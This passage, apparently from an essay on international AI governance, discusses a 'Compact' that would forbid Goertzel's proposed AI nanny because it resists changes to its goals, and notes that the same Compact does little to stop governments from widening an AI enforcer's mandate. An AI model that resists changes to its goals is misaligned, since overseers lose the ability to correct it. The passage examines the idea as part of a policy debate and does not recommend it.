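Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Compact's principle would rule out Goertzel's AI nanny, which resists changes to its goals. It would do much less to stop controllers from widening an enforcer's mandate, because a government that ordered the enforcer to search for drugs would be fully in control of it. Independent experts might object, but the Compact would have them check the developers, not the governments that give the orders.
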